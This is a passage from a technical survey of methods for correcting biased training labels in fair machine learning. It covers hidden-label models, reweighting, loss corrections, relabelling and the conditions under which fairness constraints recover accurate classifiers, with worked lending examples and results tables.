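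Dropping the naive Bayes assumption also helped. With 20 features, the average log-probability was below the true model's by 1.12 for the naive Bayes version and by 0.28 for FairPC. But the true model was itself a probabilistic circuit with equal base rates and a flip table of the assumed form, so the test shows that the algorithm can find the hidden labels when all its assumptions hold.

The three real datasets have no fair labels, so accuracy on them measures agreement with the recorded labels, which may be biased. The figure in brackets is the gap between the groups' average predictions.

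| | COMPAS | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairPC | 0.881 (0.009) | 0.822 (0.028) | 0.647 (0.056) |
| Naive Bayes with a hidden label | 0.881 (0.036) | 0.634 (0.132) | 0.499 (0.081) |
| FairLR | 0.878 (0.007) | 0.786 (0.009) | 0.711 (0.034) |
| Constraint by repeated reweighting (Reduction) | 0.882 (0.011) | 0.821 (0.019) | 0.706 (0.071) |
| Jiang and Nachum's method | 0.882 (0.049) | 0.803 (0.007) | 0.715 (0.038) |

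FairPC did well on COMPAS and Adult. On German credit it agreed with the records less often than the three non-latent methods in the table, but Choi and colleagues consider those results too noisy for firm conclusions because the dataset has only 1,000 people. They use these scores only to show that the hidden label stays close to the recorded one, and stress that matching unfair labels isn't the goal. A method that recovered the fair labels perfectly might score worse.

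### Is every gap bias?

The main objection is that FairPC attributes every difference between groups to bias, because its first assumption leaves no other explanation. On Adult, for example, FairPC estimated that about 60% of women with a positive fair label have a negative record. Suppose that men's records are accurate and that women have the same 30% base rate as men. Since 11% of women are recorded as having a high income, the bias rate would be 1 − 0.11/0.30, or 63%. This simple calculation from the parity assumption gives roughly the same figure as FairPC. FairPC's estimate was fairly consistent across different portions of the data, but every estimate relied on that assumption.

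The 60% is also hard to read as a recording error, because the label is a person's income, not a loan officer's opinion of them. Most of those women presumably did earn less. Discrimination may well be why, but that would be historical bias, and the fair label would then describe what the women would have earned without discrimination.

Some researchers would accept that assuming equal base rates is a choice of goal. Favier and colleagues treat equal base rates as a description of a fair world that the data don't reflect, and they aim to predict accurately in that world. Verwer and Calders (2013), in *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models*, acknowledge that their hidden-label model can count as positive discrimination. If the assumption is a choice of goal, evidence of real differences in income doesn't refute it. A lender that wants to know who will repay has a different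 goal and can't defend the assumption this way.

Assuming equal rates is also reasonable when the groups' true rates are known to be close. In the student data, assuming equal pass rates for girls and boys would be wrong by about 3 percentage points, which is much better than trusting the biased labels, which show a gap of about 18 points. Surveys give similar support for the assumption in the case of drug offences. Where real differences are large, FairPC would erase them, as the parity-based methods did in Adriaensen and colleagues' synthetic experiment.

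### Later models

Later researchers have mostly looked for other information to replace equal base rates. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) still trains on hidden labels from a balanced version of the data, and proves limits on how much these can differ from the recorded ones. *Don't Throw it Away!* replaces the hidden yes-or-no label with a deep network's summary of each person. In theory, the summary is independent of the group and keeps the information in the data about the true label, apart from noise and the network's approximation error. Requiring this independence again rules out real group differences in advance.

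*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) deals with a case where some records are known to be reliable. Suppose doctors test some groups for a disease less often than others, and untested patients are recorded as healthy. The method treats test results as true labels and uses EM only for the untested patients, with the classifier's current probability in place of a label. It allows the groups to have different rates of disease. However, a developer needs to know who was tested, and a bank's files don't have an equivalent record of which decisions were affected by prejudice.

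The newest hidden-label models come mainly from research on annotators and need several labels for each case. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out careless answers while keeping systematic disagreements between groups of annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a label as a measurement that depends on the item, the annotator and the circumstances. Both concern who does the labelling, so to capture bias against the people being labelled, such a model would also need separate error rates for each of their groups, which doubles the number of rates to estimate.

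*Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the Dawid–Skene method for a system of AI agents. The adapted method still assumes that annotators err independently, so it would miss a prejudice that several language models share.

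## Can biased labels be repaired by reweighting, relabelling or changing the loss?

A bank can correct for biased labels without modelling the hidden true ones. It can keep its ordinary classifier and change the training data, by giving some records more weight than others or by overwriting labels that look wrong. It can also change the loss instead. Most of these repairs are easy to add to existing software. Whether they work depends on how the labels went wrong and, for some repairs, on knowing how often the labels are wrong.

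### A labeller who stays close to the truth

Jiang and Nachum give their well-meaning but biased labeller a mathematical form. They assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as they can be while showing a given amount of bias. If the fairness criterion is statistical parity, the amount of bias is the gap between the sensitive group's rate of positive labels and the overall rate. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For an applicant with true probability p and observed probability q, it is:

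q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as a change of 0.020 on this measure, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 counts as a change of 0.044. The labeller in this model therefore marks down borderline applicants more than outstanding ones.

Solving the problem gives the true probability of each label in terms of the observed one:

P(Y = y | x) ∝ P(Ỹ = y | x) × exp(λ c(x, y))

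The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for y = 0 and y = 1 must be rescaled to add up to one. The number λ is the strength of the bias, and c expresses the fairness criterion. For statistical parity, c is 0 for a negative label. For a positive label, it is 1/Z − 1 for members of the sensitive group, where Z is their share of the population, and −1 for everyone else.

If half the applicants live in the poorer neighbourhood, these values are 1 and −1. With exp(λ) = 2, the correction doubles the odds of a positive label in the poorer neighbourhood and halves them in the richer one. The bias in this model is two-sided because the smallest change to the labels that creates a gap marks one group down and the other up.

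Within the poorer neighbourhood, doubling the odds can be compared with the correction for one-sided flips, which divides q by 1 − β:

| Observed q | True p if the odds are doubled | True p if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The two corrections give the same result at 0.40 but differ for strong applicants. A bank with an 80% cut-off would reject the applicants in the last row under the odds model and accept them under the flip model.

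Halving the odds is a suitable model for an officer who finds borderline applicants easier to refuse. If wrongful refusals were the only errors, a creditworthy applicant with a 90% chance of repaying would have a 9% risk of being wrongly refused, and a creditworthy applicant with a 50% chance would have a 33% risk. Under the flip table, both would have the same risk. But missing positives also multiply the odds by a constant, so the test that Favier and colleagues use to distinguish label bias from selection bias would classify this kind of label bias as selection bias.

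### Training with weights

The correction does not require estimating anyone's q. If w = exp(λ) is the factor for the sensitive group, each positive record in the group gets a weight of w/(1 + w) and each negative record gets 1/(1 + w). For w = 2, these weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Records outside the group get a weight of 1/2. Among 1,000 applicants in the group with a q of 0.40, the 400 approvals have a total weight of 267 and the 600 refusals have a total weight of 200. The weighted share of approvals is 267/467, or 57%, as in the table.

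Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels, whatever the loss. This holds because, for each kind of applicant, a label's weight times its observed probability equals its true probability times a number that is the same for both labels. The weights therefore restore the right mix of labels for each kind, but they also change how much each kind counts. The 1,000 applicants in the example have a total weight of 467, while 1,000 applicants with a q of 0.65 would have a total weight of 550. This makes no difference to a classifier that can fit every kind separately, but a simpler classifier will fit the heavier kinds better.

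The theorem assumes that λ is known. In practice, an algorithm finds it by trial and error:

1. Train the classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare the group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
3. Raise λ if the group's rate is too low and lower it if it is too high.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

This version applies the factor only to groups the developer lists as protected, so the richer neighbourhood's odds change only if it is also on the list.

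The algorithm sets λ to make the predictions satisfy the fairness criterion, parity, and uses no evidence about the labeller. Any λ is consistent with the files, just as many values of β are. This choice is justified only if the true labels satisfy parity, which Jiang and Nachum assume. If the base rates really differ, the weights will remove the real difference along with the bias.

Even with the right λ, the guarantee for finite data is weak when there are many features. With n cases and D features, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)). With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million (2²⁴) times as much data. The bound improves if the data vary in only a few directions.

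### What the reweighting tests measured

Jiang and Nachum tested reweighting on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They labelled a random 20% of the training images "2", then chose weights that made the classifier predict "2" for 10% of images, the correct rate.

| Training | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.85% |
| Biased labels, reweighted | 96.16% |
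| Biased labels, with a penalty for breaking the constraint | 94.05% |
| Biased labels, outputs adjusted afterwards | 89.79% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |

Reweighting recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy, but the test was fairly easy. About 80% of the sevens kept their label, so "7" was still the most likely label for a seven, and the weights only had to reduce the influence of the sevens mislabelled as twos. The method was also given the correct rate of twos. A bank would need a survey or an audit to find the equivalent rate for creditworthiness.

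The results on real data are harder to interpret because the error rates on all the fairness benchmarks measure disagreement with the observed labels, which the method treats as biased. On Adult, reweighting for statistical parity reduced the fairness violation from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.15% to 16.51%. Penalising violations during training was worse on both counts, with a violation of 0.020 and an error rate of 20.47%. The measured error on Adult also rose as λ increased from zero to its final value, which would happen whether the correction was successful or harmful.

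If the flip rates are known, the weights can be calculated from them instead of from a parity requirement. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a classifier makes the right decisions at a cut-off of one half if mistakes on recorded positives are weighted by (1 + f10 − f01)/2 and mistakes on recorded negatives by (1 − f10 + f01)/2. For a β of 0.3, the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. These weights give the right decisions only at that cut-off. For an applicant with a q of 0.65, the weighted probability is 0.78 but the true probability under this mechanism is 0.93, so a bank with a cut-off of 80% would need different weights.

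Natarajan and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't know the label error rates can tune the weights on held-out noisy data. This is bad advice for label bias because, with enough data, the uncorrected classifier matches the held-out biased labels best.

### A loss that cancels the errors

Natarajan and colleagues also show how to change the loss so that the label errors cancel out on average. Write ℓ(1) for the ordinary loss of a prediction if the label is positive and ℓ(0) for its loss if the label is negative. The aim is to find new losses, ℓ̃(1) and ℓ̃(0), whose average over the possible recorded labels equals the ordinary loss on the true label. A true positive is recorded as positive with probability 1 − f10 and as negative with probability f10, and the same reasoning applies to a true negative. This gives two equations:

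(1 − f10) ℓ̃(1) + f10 ℓ̃(0) = ℓ(1)

f01 ℓ̃(1) + (1 − f01) ℓ̃(0) = ℓ(0)

Solving them gives the corrected losses:

ℓ̃(1) = [(1 − f01) ℓ(1) − f10 ℓ(0)] / (1 − f10 − f01)

ℓ̃(0) = [(1 − f10) ℓ(0) − f01 ℓ(1)] / (1 − f10 − f01)

With one-sided bias, f01 is zero and only the loss for an approval changes, to [ℓ(1) − β ℓ(0)] / (1 − β). Suppose β is 0.21 and the classifier gives 1,000 creditworthy applicants a 0.6 chance of repaying. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.511 for an approval and 0.916 for a refusal. With correct records, the total loss would be 511. In the biased records, 210 of these applicants are marked as refusals, which contribute 192 to the loss. The corrected loss for an approval is 0.403, so the 790 approvals contribute 318, and the total is again 511. Forward correction has the same goal but weakens the effect of refusals, whereas this method adjusts the loss for approvals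 to compensate for them.

The cancellation works only on average. As the predicted probability of repayment approaches 1, ℓ(0) grows without limit, so the corrected loss for an approval falls towards minus infinity. At a prediction of 0.95, it is already −0.73. A large network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by memorising which applicants have approvals on file. Natarajan and colleagues' lemma assumes a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded. They offer some reassurance for simpler models, because the corrected loss for logistic regression is still convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum.

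### Why the correction becomes unstable

Subtracting one corrected loss from the other gives a simple result:

ℓ̃(1) − ℓ̃(0) = [ℓ(1) − ℓ(0)] / (1 − f10 − f01)

The correction therefore magnifies the effect of each recorded label. The recorded labels preserve only a fraction 1 − f10 − f01 of the difference between creditworthy people and everyone else. Multiplying by 1/(1 − f10 − f01) restores the full difference but also magnifies chance variation. The variance grows with the square of this multiplier, and the amount of data needed grows at roughly the same rate.

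| f10 + f01 | Multiplier on each label's effect | Multiplier on the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 |

The error bound in Natarajan and colleagues contains a term of up to 2/(1 − f10 − f01), so it grows for the same reason. Small mistakes in the flip rates also have a large effect on the multiplier near the bottom of the table. If the rates actually sum to 0.90 and the developer assumes 0.92, the multiplier will be 12.5 instead of 10.

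### Separate rates for each group

Wang and colleagues apply this loss with separate flip rates for each group, as label bias requires. They also test an alternative based on *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), which addresses the problem that most corrections for noisy labels require known error rates. Peer loss starts with the loss for a person's own recorded label and subtracts a multiple of the loss for a random pairing of one person's prediction with another person's label. A classifier that has learned only the overall approval rate does as well on random pairs as on real ones, so it gains nothing. For each group, the method needs only the sum of the two flip rates, but the simple version is exact only if half the group's true labels are positive. Otherwise the developer has to tune the multiple.

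The main experiments flipped training labels in five standard datasets and left the test labels unchanged. On Adult, the flip rates for women were 15% for positive labels and 45% for negative labels, and the rates for men were 55% and 35%. Every classifier had to satisfy equalized odds to within two percentage points during training. The last column gives the gap between women and men in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger.

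| Training on Adult | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 83.8% | 0.5 points |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 76.1% | 8.4 points |
| Unbiased loss, true flip rates | 81.2% | 1.5 points |
| Unbiased loss, estimated flip rates | 76.0% | 1.4 points |
| Peer loss, true flip rates | 77.0% | 1.2 points |
| Peer loss, estimated flip rates | 75.1% | 1.7 points |

Both corrections greatly reduced the gap. With the true flip rates, the unbiased loss also recovered most of the lost accuracy, but with estimated rates it recovered none. The men's flip rates add up to 0.90, so the correction multiplied the effect of each man's label by ten. This probably explains much of the instability with estimated rates, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.5 points over five runs.

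Results were worse on German credit, the smallest dataset. The unbiased loss with true rates widened the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points. Peer loss with true rates had no gap and an accuracy of 70.0%, but a classifier that called everyone a good risk would do about the same, since 70% of the people in the dataset are good risks.

Correcting labels that don't need it can make a model worse. Wang and colleagues also ran their methods on Adult without adding any noise, and the unbiased loss with estimated rates lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Some of the original labels may be wrong, but more likely the estimation procedure counted ordinary unpredictability as label error.

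### Fairness constraints on noisy labels

Wang and colleagues also prove an extreme version of their earlier result on Adult, where requiring equal true positive rates on noisy labels made predictions worse for both women and men. They consider two groups with identical true data, one with accurate labels and the other with symmetric noise. A classifier that treats the groups alike can have equal true positive rates on the recorded labels only if it accepts people who deserve a positive prediction at the same rate as people who don't, which makes it useless.

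Suppose, for example, that half of each group are true positives, and noise flips 30% of the labels in one group. A classifier accepts 90% of true positives and 10% of true negatives in both groups. In the noisy group, only 70% of the recorded positives are real, so the measured true positive rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. The classifier is fair, but the groups' measured true positive rates differ by 24 points. Making the classifier more accurate would widen this gap. To close it, a classifier would have to accept true positives and true negatives at the same rate or, if it can use group membership, reject more true positives in the group with accurate labels.

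Wang and colleagues propose correcting the constraint as well as the loss, but their formula has a flaw. It calculates the true positive rate as (1 − f10) times the acceptance rate among recorded positives plus f10 times the acceptance rate among recorded negatives. This assumes that the prediction is independent of the true label, given the recorded label. A good classifier violates that assumption because it predicts the true label better than the recorded label does. In the example, a perfect classifier would accept 70% of the noisy group's recorded positives and 30% of its recorded negatives. The formula gives a true positive rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, but the real rate is 100%.

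A valid correction would start from the share of recorded positives that are truly positive, which depends on both the base rate and the flip rates. The smaller gaps in the experiments may therefore result more from the corrected loss than from the corrected constraint.

### Changing the labels

Massaging, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders introduced in 2009, changes individual labels. A developer trains a model on the recorded labels and uses it to rank people. The developer then relabels the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group as positive, and an equal number of the lowest-ranked positives in the other group as negative, until both groups have the same positive rate.

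The bank's original files contain 540 approvals per 1,000 applicants in the poorer neighbourhood and 600 in the richer one. Massaging would change 30 labels in each, leaving 570 approvals in both. If the labels have a one-sided bias of 10%, all 30 changes in the richer neighbourhood are mistakes, because everyone approved there would repay. In the poorer neighbourhood, 60 refusals were wrong, so 30 changes could correct at most half of them. This helps explain how massaging could narrow the gap on the student data while making predictions of the real exam results less accurate.

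The method in *FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) trains a model on the majority group and applies it to the minority. It changes only negative labels, making them positive where the model predicts a positive. An optional second stage trains on the minority and removes positive labels from the majority. Training on the majority keeps the minority's biased labels from influencing the model, but it assumes that the features have the same meaning in both groups.

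On synthetic data, the method had a "correct flip rate" of 86.7%, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on everyone. Sengamedu and Pham define this as a true positive rate, so it appears to be the share of tampered labels that the method restored. It doesn't count correct labels that the method changed, and the method changed slightly more of those than the simpler model did. The method also made the positive rates on real datasets more equal, but that is weak evidence that it changed the right labels, since a developer can make the rates nearly equal by adjusting the threshold for changing a label.

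Jiang and Nachum also warn, citing a 2016 law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, that the law may prohibit changing labels as training on falsified data. They present reweighting as safer because it leaves every recorded label unchanged. That may not settle the legal question, because their weights still make an approval count for more in one group than in another.

### Removing suspicious records

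Confident learning looks for label errors by comparing each label with a model's prediction. It uses two thresholds: the average predicted probability of a positive label among people labelled positive, and the average predicted probability of a negative label among people labelled negative. If approved applicants have an average predicted probability of approval of 0.7, a refused applicant with a prediction of 0.8 counts as a probable error. The method estimates the flip rates from these probable errors, then removes the errors from the data and retrains the classifier. Wang and colleagues estimated their flip rates this way.

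Zhang and colleagues adapted confident learning to label bias. They point out that a model may be unsure about members of a small group because it has seen few of them, so low confidence in a label doesn't always mean that the label is wrong. Their version trains one model on each group, applies both to everyone, and lowers the thresholds so that more of the less certain cases are kept. They compared it with plain confident learning, reweighting and peer loss, after flipping 40% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between the groups.

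| | Adult: error | Adult: gap | COMPAS: error | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confident learning | 21.5% | 0.16 | 32.1% | 0.19 |
| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | 17.5% | 0.10 | 41.2% | 0.04 |
| Peer loss with group rates | 18.7% | 0.11 | 41.4% | 0.08 |
| Zhang and colleagues' version | 17.5% | 0.09 | 30.1% | 0.16 |

On Adult, reweighting and the adapted confident learning were about equally good. On COMPAS, removing records gave far fewer errors, while reweighting gave a much smaller gap. Some of these "errors" may be correct predictions, because COMPAS includes people whose reoffending was not recorded.

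### Neighbours and influence

To find wrong labels, *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) links each person to the ten people with the most similar features. It then scores each label on how much it conflicts with the neighbours' labels (weight 0.6), how unsure a classifier is about the person (0.2), and how much changing the label would improve statistical parity (0.2). The parity requirement also determines how many labels to change.

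They tested this on a million bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, by adding label errors only among applicants aged 50 or over. With 5% noise, the new method's AUC on clean test labels was 0.874, compared with 0.813 for an earlier method. With 20% noise, the AUCs were 0.799 and 0.752. The comparison was uneven, because the new method's scores came from one chosen configuration while the earlier method's were averages over 50 random ones.

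The experiment also suited a parity rule because the researchers had shuffled the ages, so age had no real connection with fraud. If 5% of the labels in each class flipped, about 6% of the older applicants would be labelled as fraudsters, and around four fifths of those labels would be false. Making the groups' rates equal would then remove mostly false labels. In less favourable data, the neighbour score could be unfair. Sulaiman and Roy note that people in sparse minority regions of the graph tend to have more neighbours with different labels, which makes their labels look more suspect.

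Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, look for training labels that cause mistakes. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test case k would change if a training case j counted slightly more:

influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j)

Here ∇L is the slope of a case's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is a matrix describing how sharply the total loss curves around the trained model. A positive value means the training case increases the error on the test case. The researchers averaged each training case's values over all misclassified test cases and flagged the training labels with the highest averages.

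They tested the method on about 11,800 handwritten fours and nines after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the changed labels (about 1,070) and only 0.40% of the correct ones (about 42). On chest X-rays, the method separated wrong from correct labels much less clearly. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. This may be partly because the calculation covered only the last layer of a much larger network.

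The method also requires a way to tell which test predictions are mistakes. If a bank's test labels are biased too, a correct prediction about a wrongly refused applicant will count as a mistake, and the method may flag the accurate records that produced it. The bank would need audited cases to avoid this.

### Unfair or merely surprising?

Apart from their parity rules, these methods look for labels that are surprising given the features. With handwritten digits, a surprising label is usually wrong, because a clear nine can't be a four. But a loan applicant who looks strong may still default, so a surprising refusal may be correct.

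Under one-sided bias, an applicant with true probability p is wrongly refused with probability pβ and rightly refused with probability 1 − p. Changing a refusal to an approval is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only if pβ is larger than 1 − p, which means:

p > 1 / (1 + β)

At a β of 0.10, the applicant needs a 91% chance of repaying, and at a β of 0.21, an 83% chance. Among refused applicants with an 80% chance of repaying and a β of 0.10, only 29% would repay. A method that relabels every refusal as positive when a model predicts a positive would mislabel the other 71%.

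The resulting classifier may still make the right decisions at a cut-off of one half. If every applicant of this kind now has a positive label, the classifier will accept them all, which is correct when 80% would repay. But it will predict that they are certain to repay, and it will predict the same for applicants with a 55% chance of repaying. A bank that lends only to applicants with at least a 75% chance would then lend to many people it should refuse. Removing the suspicious refusals instead of relabelling them has the same effect, since only approvals remain.

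Strong bias can also make unfair labels look typical. Suppose applicants from the poorer neighbourhood have an 80% chance of repaying and β is 0.6. Only 32% of them are recorded as approved, so a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will predict refusal. A search for unusual labels would flag the approvals, all of which are correct. Training on the other group, as Sengamedu and Pham do, avoids this problem, but it will also count any real difference between the groups as label error.

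None of these scores shows that a label was unfair, but they can help a bank decide which files to check first.

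## When does a fairness constraint recover the right classifier?

A developer can also leave the biased records as they are and choose the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint, such as equal opportunity. Accuracy here means agreement with the records, which adding a constraint can't improve, so researchers often describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. Favier and colleagues call the trade-off false when the records are biased, and Blum and Stangl prove that a constraint can then lead to the classifier that is best on the true labels.

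### A constraint that raises accuracy

In Blum and Stangl's model, the best possible classifier sorts applicants in each neighbourhood into promising and unpromising. It is wrong about a share η of each kind, so a promising applicant repays with probability 1 − η and an unpromising one with probability η. The same share of applicants is promising in each neighbourhood, so the base rates are equal. A share r of all applicants live in the poorer neighbourhood, where officers wrongly refuse creditworthy people at bias rate β. The classifier may use a different rule for each neighbourhood.

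Suppose there are 3,000 applicants, half of them promising, with r = 1/3, η = 0.2 and β = 0.6.

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Approved on file | Refused on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, promising | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Richer, unpromising | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| Poorer, promising | 400 | 100 | 160 | 340 |
| Poorer, unpromising | 100 | 400 | 40 | 460 |

Most of the promising applicants from the poorer neighbourhood have a refusal on file, so an unconstrained classifier rejects the whole neighbourhood.

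| Rule | Errors against the files | Errors about repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Accept promising applicants from both neighbourhoods | 780 (26%) | 600 (20%) |
| Accept promising applicants from the richer neighbourhood only | 600 (20%) | 900 (30%) |
| Reject everyone | 1,200 (40%) | 1,500 (50%) |

Equal opportunity rules out the second row, because that classifier accepts 80% of the recorded positives in the richer neighbourhood and none in the poorer one. The first row satisfies the constraint, with a measured true positive rate of 80% in both neighbourhoods (800/1,000 in the richer and 160/200 in the poorer). The rates match because the officers wrongly refused the same share of creditworthy people among promising and unpromising applicants, so the remaining approvals contain both in their original proportions. Imposing the constraint raises true accuracy by ten points, although accuracy measured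 on the recorded labels falls by six.

Equalized odds is stricter, and it fails here because the wrongly refused applicants count as negatives, and many of them are promising. The best classifier accepts 200 of the 1,000 recorded negatives in the richer neighbourhood (20%) and 340 of the 800 in the poorer one (42.5%). Its real false positive rate is 20% in both neighbourhoods, but it violates the constraint on the biased files, so training can't select it.

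### The recovery condition

Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier from label bias if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2β) − η) > 0

The first term is the surplus of approvals over refusals among promising applicants in the richer neighbourhood, and the second is the same surplus in the poorer one. The condition therefore requires promising applicants across both neighbourhoods combined to have more approvals than refusals on file. In the example they have 960 approvals and 540 refusals, and the formula gives 0.28.

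The proof has four steps:

1. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased files, as shown above.
2. Take any other classifier that satisfies it. If it rejects some promising applicants in a neighbourhood while accepting some unpromising ones, exchange the two in proportions that keep the measured true positive rate fixed. The same number of recorded positives then comes from fewer accepted people, so the errors against the files fall.
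3. After these exchanges, the classifier errs in only one direction in each neighbourhood. Equal true positive rates then require the same direction and the same amount in both.
4. The number of errors changes in a straight line with that amount, so the lowest total is at one end of the range. The only candidates are the best classifier, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone. With label flips alone, accepting everyone never wins, and the best classifier beats rejecting everyone exactly when the condition holds.

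Now suppose the neighbourhoods are the same size (r = 1/2), the features are less informative (η = 0.4) and β is again 0.6. The formula gives −0.16. With 1,000 applicants from each neighbourhood, half of them promising, the promising applicants have 420 approvals and 580 refusals on file. Under equal opportunity, the most accurate classifier on the files rejects everyone in both neighbourhoods and misclassifies 50% of applicants, compared with 40% for the best classifier. Without the constraint, training would have rejected everyone only in the poorer neighbourhood and misclassified 45%, so the constraint extends the blanket rejection to the richer neighbourhood without helping anyone in the poorer one.

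Rearranging the condition shows how much bias the constraint can withstand:

β < (1 − 2η) / (2r(1 − η))

An unconstrained classifier fails once the bias rate reaches the same expression without r. Equal opportunity therefore raises the tolerable bias rate by a factor of 1/r, where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the data. In the second example, the limit rises from 1/6 to 1/3. In the first, it rises from 0.375 to above one, so the constraint works for any bias rate below one. Blum and Stangl point out that a small r helps because the advantaged group's accurate records then make up most of the data.

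### Does statistical parity fail?

Blum and Stangl reject statistical parity for both missing positives and flipped labels, but their counterexample covers only missing positives. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants from the poorer neighbourhood would repay, the features identify them perfectly, and half of those who would repay are missing from the files. The files then contain 250 people who would repay and 500 who would not. The best classifier accepts a third of the people in these files but half of those from the richer neighbourhood, so it violates parity. If the richer neighbourhood is large enough that its rule stays the same, a classifier trained under parity has to accept 375 of the 750, including 125 who would not repay.

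Blum and Stangl say only that parity has similar limitations for flipped labels, which appears to be wrong under their own assumptions. The best classifier uses only a person's features, and flipping a label doesn't change those. In the first example, the best classifier accepts half of each neighbourhood whatever the officers did, so it satisfies parity on the biased files, while the classifier that rejects only the poorer neighbourhood violates it.

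*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the right classifier under parity. When labels are flipped but no records are missing, it simplifies to the condition for equal opportunity. The theorem is also meant to cover missing records, but that part is doubtful because Blum and Stangl's counterexample meets the condition and parity still fails to recover the right classifier.

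Parity can do better than equal opportunity when the flips are uneven. Suppose the officers in the first example wrongly refuse 60% of the creditworthy people who look promising but none of those who look unpromising. The best classifier now has a measured true positive rate of 160/260, or 62%, in the poorer neighbourhood, so it violates equal opportunity. It still satisfies parity, and no other classifier that does so makes fewer errors when measured against the files. But parity recovers the best classifier only if that classifier accepts the same share of each group.

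### Recovery by reweighting

Blum and Stangl also analyse a simpler remedy, which counts each approval in the poorer neighbourhood Z times, so that both neighbourhoods have the same weighted share of approvals. If π is the share of positive labels in the richer neighbourhood,

Z = (1 − π(1 − β)) / ((1 − β)(1 − π))

With π = 0.5 and β = 0.6, Z is 4. The bank can calculate Z without knowing β by dividing the odds of approval in the richer neighbourhood's files by the odds in the poorer one's. In the first example, the weighting makes the 160 approvals of promising applicants count as 640, against 340 refusals, and the 40 approvals of unpromising applicants count as 160, against 460 refusals. A classifier trained on the weighted records therefore accepts the promising applicants and rejects the unpromising ones. Any weight between about 2.1 and 11.5 would have the same effect.

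This also works in the second example, where equal opportunity failed. After weighting, promising applicants have 480 approvals and 380 refusals, while unpromising ones have 320 approvals and 420 refusals. Under pure label bias, the proof holds for any β below one, whatever the size of the group.

Equal opportunity does better than reweighting when positives are mislabelled and negatives are also missing. Suppose 300 of 1,200 applicants from the poorer neighbourhood would repay, and the features identify them perfectly. Officers wrongly refuse 150 of the 300, and two thirds of the 900 true negatives never enter the files. That leaves 150 approvals among 600 people, or 25%, the same share as in complete and accurate records. The richer neighbourhood also has 25%, so Z is 1 and the weights change nothing. But the files now contain 150 approvals and 150 refusals for creditworthy applicants,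 and with slightly more bias the trained classifier would reject them all. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier, because the remaining approvals are a representative sample of the true positives.

### Testing the trade-off

Wick and colleagues investigated the trade-off with simulations in which they knew both the biased and the unbiased labels. Their fairness measure was the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive predictions, so they tested statistical parity, not equal opportunity. They compared ordinary classifiers with three methods that promote parity: reweighting the training data, penalising unequal predictions on the training data, and a new method that applies the penalty to unlabelled data. The penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities:

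C = (average for the protected group − average for everyone else)²

Unlabelled data can serve here because the penalty uses only predictions and group membership.

Wick and colleagues found that fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when scored on the biased labels. When scored on the unbiased labels, the fairer classifiers were more accurate than an ordinary classifier, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. The simulations assumed equal base rates, which favours parity. Wick and colleagues concede that the result may look obvious but note that it was not guaranteed, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair.

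The test was repeated on COMPAS, with the recorded reoffending treated as true and bias added to it. After cases were removed to equalise the base rates, the results were similar. When the real difference in base rates was kept, enforcing parity reduced accuracy at low levels of label bias and improved it only once there was enough bias. A developer who doesn't know how much of a gap is due to bias can't tell whether enforcing parity will reduce accuracy or improve it.

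Another experiment kept label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positive cases in the protected group rarer in the training data. The ordinary classifier was unfair to the protected group. Reweighting and the penalty on training data overcompensated and were unfair to everyone else, as one would expect from Blum and Stangl's counterexample. The method with unlabelled data kept the ratio close to one and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier. However, the simulated unlabelled data had no selection bias, an advantage a bank would not have if its whole pool of applicants were unrepresentative.

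NeurIPS 2019 accepted the work. According to the summary of the reviews, reviewers found the ideas unusually interesting but were still dissatisfied with the experiments.

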